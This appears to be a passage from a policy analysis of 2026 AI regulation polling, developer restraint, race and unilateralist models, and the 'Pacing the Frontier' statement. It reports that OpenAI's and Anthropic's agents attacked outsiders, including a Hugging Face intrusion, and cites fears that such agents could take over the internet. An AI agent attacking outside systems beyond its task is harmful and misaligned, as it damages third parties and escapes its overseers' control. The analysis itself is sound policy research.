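Most Americans wanted stricter rules before they could have heard about OpenAI's agents. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about specific measures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed mostly the same people twice, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers the weeks before and after the disclosure.

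| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first wave | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | 65% say the government has done "too little" to regulate AI |
| Balara (Fox News) | Published 28 May | Registered voters | 77% call federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | 65% prefer required government review of the most capable models, 22% voluntary review |
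| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | 80% support federal power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second wave | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | 68% say "too little" |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 adults | 59% want AI strictly regulated because of its risks, 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation |

Question wording explains some of the differences between the polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question mentioned no cost, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative because they set each option against the strongest objection to it. Annenberg's poll is the best guide to the level of concern because its panel was randomly selected. The institute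 recruited people who sign up for online surveys, and Rutgers also used a non-random sample.

People can also support a power in principle without having a view on its use. While the government was keeping Fable 5 off the market, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety. Fifty-six percent said they didn't know enough about the dispute to judge. In the remaining group, the government had roughly twice as much support as Anthropic.

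Annenberg surveyed the public before and after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the executive order and the order against Anthropic. The share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2). The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise. The events that changed federal policy barely changed these answers. The survey was able to detect a real change, since opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

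The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't measure the intrusion's effect. It is still a good baseline for a later survey.

### Whether hearing about the intrusion changes minds

The best evidence on this comes from focus groups. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

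The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

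A month after the disclosure, most participants had never heard of the intrusion, which supports the earlier judgement that it was a poor focusing event for the general public. The results also suggest that indifference was not the reason. A real case may persuade people who aren't persuaded by an expert's prediction, particularly if they distrust the expert.

But the focus groups can't show how large the effect was. Engagious also dropped a weak argument from the script, that AI makes people less intelligent, and added an acknowledgment that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The August participants might have reacted better to the new script even without the Hugging Face story. They also heard the story in a message designed to persuade them, which is quite different from seeing a headline.

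Public support for specific AI rules had less room to grow than the reaction suggests. In July, participants in Engagious's research already supported all six policies it tested, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives remained suspicious of "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures. The intrusion may therefore do more to make people care about the subject than to change which rules they favour.

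A third Annenberg wave with the same question could show whether opinion moved after July, but it might not be sensitive enough. If a fifth of adults have heard of the intrusion, and one in ten of them switch to "too little" because of it, the national figure would rise by only two points. Annenberg's comparison of its first two waves had a margin of error of nearly five points, or just under four among people who answered both times.

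Rutgers may already have data that could show whether answers changed after the disclosure. If its interviews were spread evenly over the four weeks, about 2,900 people answered before the disclosure and 2,200 afterwards. With samples of that size, a change of three or four points would probably be detectable, but the later interviews cover only the first 12 days after the disclosure, when few people knew the details.

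Comparing opinion before and after the intrusion would not separate its effect from that of everything else that happened that summer, including Anthropic's disclosures and the election campaign. Comparing people who had heard of the intrusion with those who had not would also be unreliable, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. Researchers could avoid these problems with an experiment in which they give a neutral account of the intrusion to a randomly chosen half of a large sample, ask everyone the same questions about regulation, and ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

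Even a large, lasting effect on public opinion would not show that opinion changes the law. In June, voters preferred mandatory review to voluntary review by almost three to one, a week after the president signed an order making review voluntary.

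## Whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk

Without a federal law on the most capable models, restraint still depends largely on the developers. The obvious objection to holding back alone is that a rival will soon build something similar, so the danger will arrive anyway and the careful company will have given up the benefits of its model for very little. Anthropic used this argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

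Defenders of restraint reply that even a short lead gives security teams time to fix software, and that when one company holds back, others can more easily do the same. Whether these arguments hold depends on how soon rivals catch up and whether they follow the example.

### When a rival may release the model anyway

The earlier worked example, in which a developer could release a model at once or test it first, left out rivals. Now suppose that if the developer withholds a dangerous model, a rival releases an equally dangerous one with probability r. Withholding then prevents an expected loss of only (1 − r) × L, but still gives up the benefit V. Waiting pays when

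p × d × ((1 − r) × L − V) > c.

With the same numbers as before, the left side is 36 if no rival will release such a model, 16 if r is 50%, and 10 if r is 65%. The delay costs 10, so above 65% the developer does better by releasing at once. Above 90%, by this formula, the developer does better by releasing even a model it knows to be dangerous. A company that wants to release a model can therefore justify doing so by assuming that its rivals are close behind.

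The formula leaves out several things that favour waiting:

- **Benefits from the rival's model.** If customers get the same benefits from the rival, withholding gives up less, and the cut-off rises from 65% to about 72%.
- **Repairs.** Even if a rival is certain to release, waiting pays if defenders use the time to reduce the damage by more than 35%.
- **Imitation.** Suppose r would be 80% if rivals ignored the developer's example, but is 60% because some of them follow it. The left side rises from 4 to 12, and waiting becomes worthwhile.

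It also leaves out the possibility that a company that loses customers by waiting will have less money for safety research and less influence over what the industry does next.

### How far behind the rivals are

Estimates of the lead vary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that models with downloadable weights lag by only a few months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap as considerably narrower than before. Its example is a downloadable model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed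 model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

These figures are hard to compare with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 6 to 10 months for cyber tasks, since a model can match a rival on one test and still be much worse at a long cyberattack. But they all suggest a developer has months rather than years before rivals catch up.

The value of r therefore depends on how long defenders need. Suppose rivals take six months on average to release a match, and the chance of a release is the same each week until one happens. The chance of a match within nine weeks, the time the public waited for a model of Mythos Preview's class, is about 29%, and within a year it is 86%. On these assumptions, restraint is worthwhile if defenders can make the most important repairs within about six months, but not if they need a year.

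Attackers also differ in how much a delay affects them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a state agency may be able to steal a model, imitate it or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital's security staff can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. A year after the decision, these attackers would be 39 percentage points more likely to have the ability with immediate release than without it, and the defenders 50 points more likely. The numbers are illustrative, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is better. Release would give opportunistic criminals almost the full benefit of the model, since they have few other ways to get one like it.

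Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish their repairs before the public release and before attackers get a substitute for the model. If repairs take three months on average and attackers obtain substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, defenders finish in time about 47% of the time with a nine-week head start and about 74% with a six-month one. Even an unlimited head start would not raise this above 81%, because some attackers will get a substitute before the repairs are done. Faster repairs would raise that limit.

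### What waiting costs a company

Dean Ball, who later signed Pacing the Frontier as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explained the commercial pressure in June, when the government was restricting new models. In an extract published by Willison (2026), he argues that companies recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. He adds that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would build them to serve a hundred approved customers.

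If the profitable period lasts six months and ends when rivals catch up, a nine-week delay would remove about 35% of it, and the 27 days between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and its release would remove 15%. But this loss falls mainly on a company that waits alone. If every company waited nine weeks, rivals would catch up nine weeks later too, and each company would keep most of its profitable period. Ball's argument therefore explains well why companies rarely wait alone, and it also gives them a reason to want a common rule.

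Qi's model of two competing companies leads to a similar conclusion. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, so both release earlier than would be best for society. Promises to wait can hold if each company can see what the other has promised and detect a breach. Qi also finds that a compulsory delay makes matters worse, because companies would finish their models sooner so that the delay starts earlier. But this finding assumes that all work on a model stops once the delay starts, whereas Anthropic built new safeguards while Mythos Preview was restricted.

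### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The model, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

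Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take care equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more, the second team would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake the leader rather than let it win.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can increase with more teams and, more surprisingly, with better information about who is ahead.

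For release decisions, the model implies a limit on how careful a developer can be, which depends on its lead and on how much its rivals would mind losing. Reducing enmity raises that limit, just as a longer lead does. The model suits a race to superintelligence better than a decision like the one about Astra, because it assumes a single winner and a single disaster. Companies that release hacking tools can all do damage, and none of them wins permanently.

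*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the risk from such a race. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and the risk falls less than it would under the common limit.

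The 75% comes from a scenario, not a measurement, and Gan also examines a case where it is 25%. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Even in a model where competition causes most of the danger, one developer's restraint lowers the risk somewhat.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study of a laboratory game, found that participants took their opponent's last move into account and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A cautious move may therefore encourage caution in a rival, but a cautious player who falls behind will be tempted to stop being cautious. Companies may behave differently because they have boards and investors.

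### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that would exist even without competition. When several developers could each release a similar model, whether one is released depends on the most optimistic developer, even if none of them is greedy or careless. Suppose five developers have models that are too dangerous to release. Each tests its own model honestly but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

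The proposed remedy is for each developer to take the others' decisions into account. If four companies with similar models have held back, the fifth should suspect that its own tests missed something. This matters most when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because a mistake there is permanent for everybody.

With the same numbers, one developer's restraint lowers the risk modestly. If one of the five promises not to release without the others' agreement, only four can make the mistake alone, and the chance of a release falls from 41% to 34%. In reality, developers use similar tests and may all miss the same danger, so their errors aren't independent. Deferring to others can also delay a useful release if most of them are too cautious.

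Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse by sharing test results with one another. But in Armstrong's model, knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, and a test of hacking skill reveals both how dangerous a model is and how advanced its developer is. Developers might avoid part of this problem by sending their results to a shared evaluator, which could warn a company without revealing its rivals' scores.

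### What the frameworks allow when rivals release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards in one area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

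The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It doesn't commit the company to the protections it describes, because adopting them may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy also allows arguments from marginal risk, but requires extra approval when a case relies heavily on them.

OpenAI's clause improves on the informal version of the argument by requiring proof of what a rival has already done, rather than a forecast that somebody will do it. The condition about keeping stronger safeguards should also prevent a complete race to the bottom between companies with the same rule. But it gives little protection if the least careful developer has no safeguards, since almost anything would be stronger. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

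### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

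In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the open letter on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count by company: 546 people from Anthropic (about 9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

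OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Many people signed, but they agreed only in part. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

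#### "The companies could simply stop"

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models on its own for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check that it was doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both suggested that they would stop if others did, so the pause would test whether they meant it. Rivals would be unlikely to gain much in three months. A reader replied that Anthropic could make this move only once and that it was very unlikely to lead to a worldwide pause.

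A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post gives another defence of continuing. If Anthropic believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company that considers itself the most careful can use it, even though only one of them can be the most careful.

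Anthropic has since taken smaller steps on its own. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities.

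The six-week pause will probably delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a delay of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over the research. Lifland expects it to delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model and are uncertain, but they suggest that a company should slow the process that speeds up AI development rather than a single training run.

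#### "China would not wait"

Many American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable partly for this reason. China isn't obviously receptive to slowing down either. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic".

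The objection is stronger against a long unilateral pause than against what the signatories requested. They want international tools, and a lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough to allow a six-week delay. It is too short for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small, so he wants an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

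Racing also affects what China does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and so helps create the danger of being overtaken that it fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for America and China to cooperate on safety research. Assuming that China's pace is fixed therefore makes unilateral restraint look worse than it may be, though neither argument shows that China would slow down if America did.

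### What prompted the statement

The statement's signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Judging by the text, this concern was the main reason for the statement, though Nolan wrote in September that the wave of incidents had prompted it. The signatories did not mention Hugging Face.

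On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. It reported then that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its research on AI that improves itself, and OpenAI likewise referred to the acceleration of AI development. It also seems unlikely that organisers agreed on a text and recruited more than a thousand people from rival companies entirely within the week after the disclosure.

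The intrusion probably added signatures and urgency. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the AI researcher David Krueger guesses that many people signed out of a general unease with several causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later gave both the growing role of AI in building AI and the intrusion as reasons for slowing down, in that order. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet. The workers' statement therefore fits the view that an incident helps people who are already prepared, but it isn't good evidence that a warning shot can create a movement for restraint.

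### How to tell whether restraint spreads

Amodei believes good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's competing at the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field, and that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without leading.

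It is unclear so far whether one developer's restraint leads others to follow. In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. But both companies had just discovered that their agents had attacked outsiders, so they may have been reacting to similar problems rather than to each other. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This is a slightly better example, though Anthropic may have anticipated a measure that the government already wanted.

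Better evidence of imitation would be a company adopting a costly measure soon after a rival does, without an incident of its own or government pressure. Anthropic's training delay, from November to January, offers a test. If Google or OpenAI postpones a comparable training run in the next few months and no incident explains it, imitation becomes more plausible. If they bring their launches forward while Anthropic waits, the objection to unilateral restraint gains support. Outsiders would also have to confirm that a delay is real, since a company could announce one when it had already planned to use its computers for something else.

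Counting releases won't settle the question soon. To distinguish reliably between rivals that release 80% of the time and rivals that release 60%, researchers would need roughly 80 comparable cases of each kind, and the leading companies make only a few such decisions a year. Evaluators inside the companies could learn more by recording each planned launch date in advance and, when a company changes it, whether the people responsible cited a rival's restraint as a reason.
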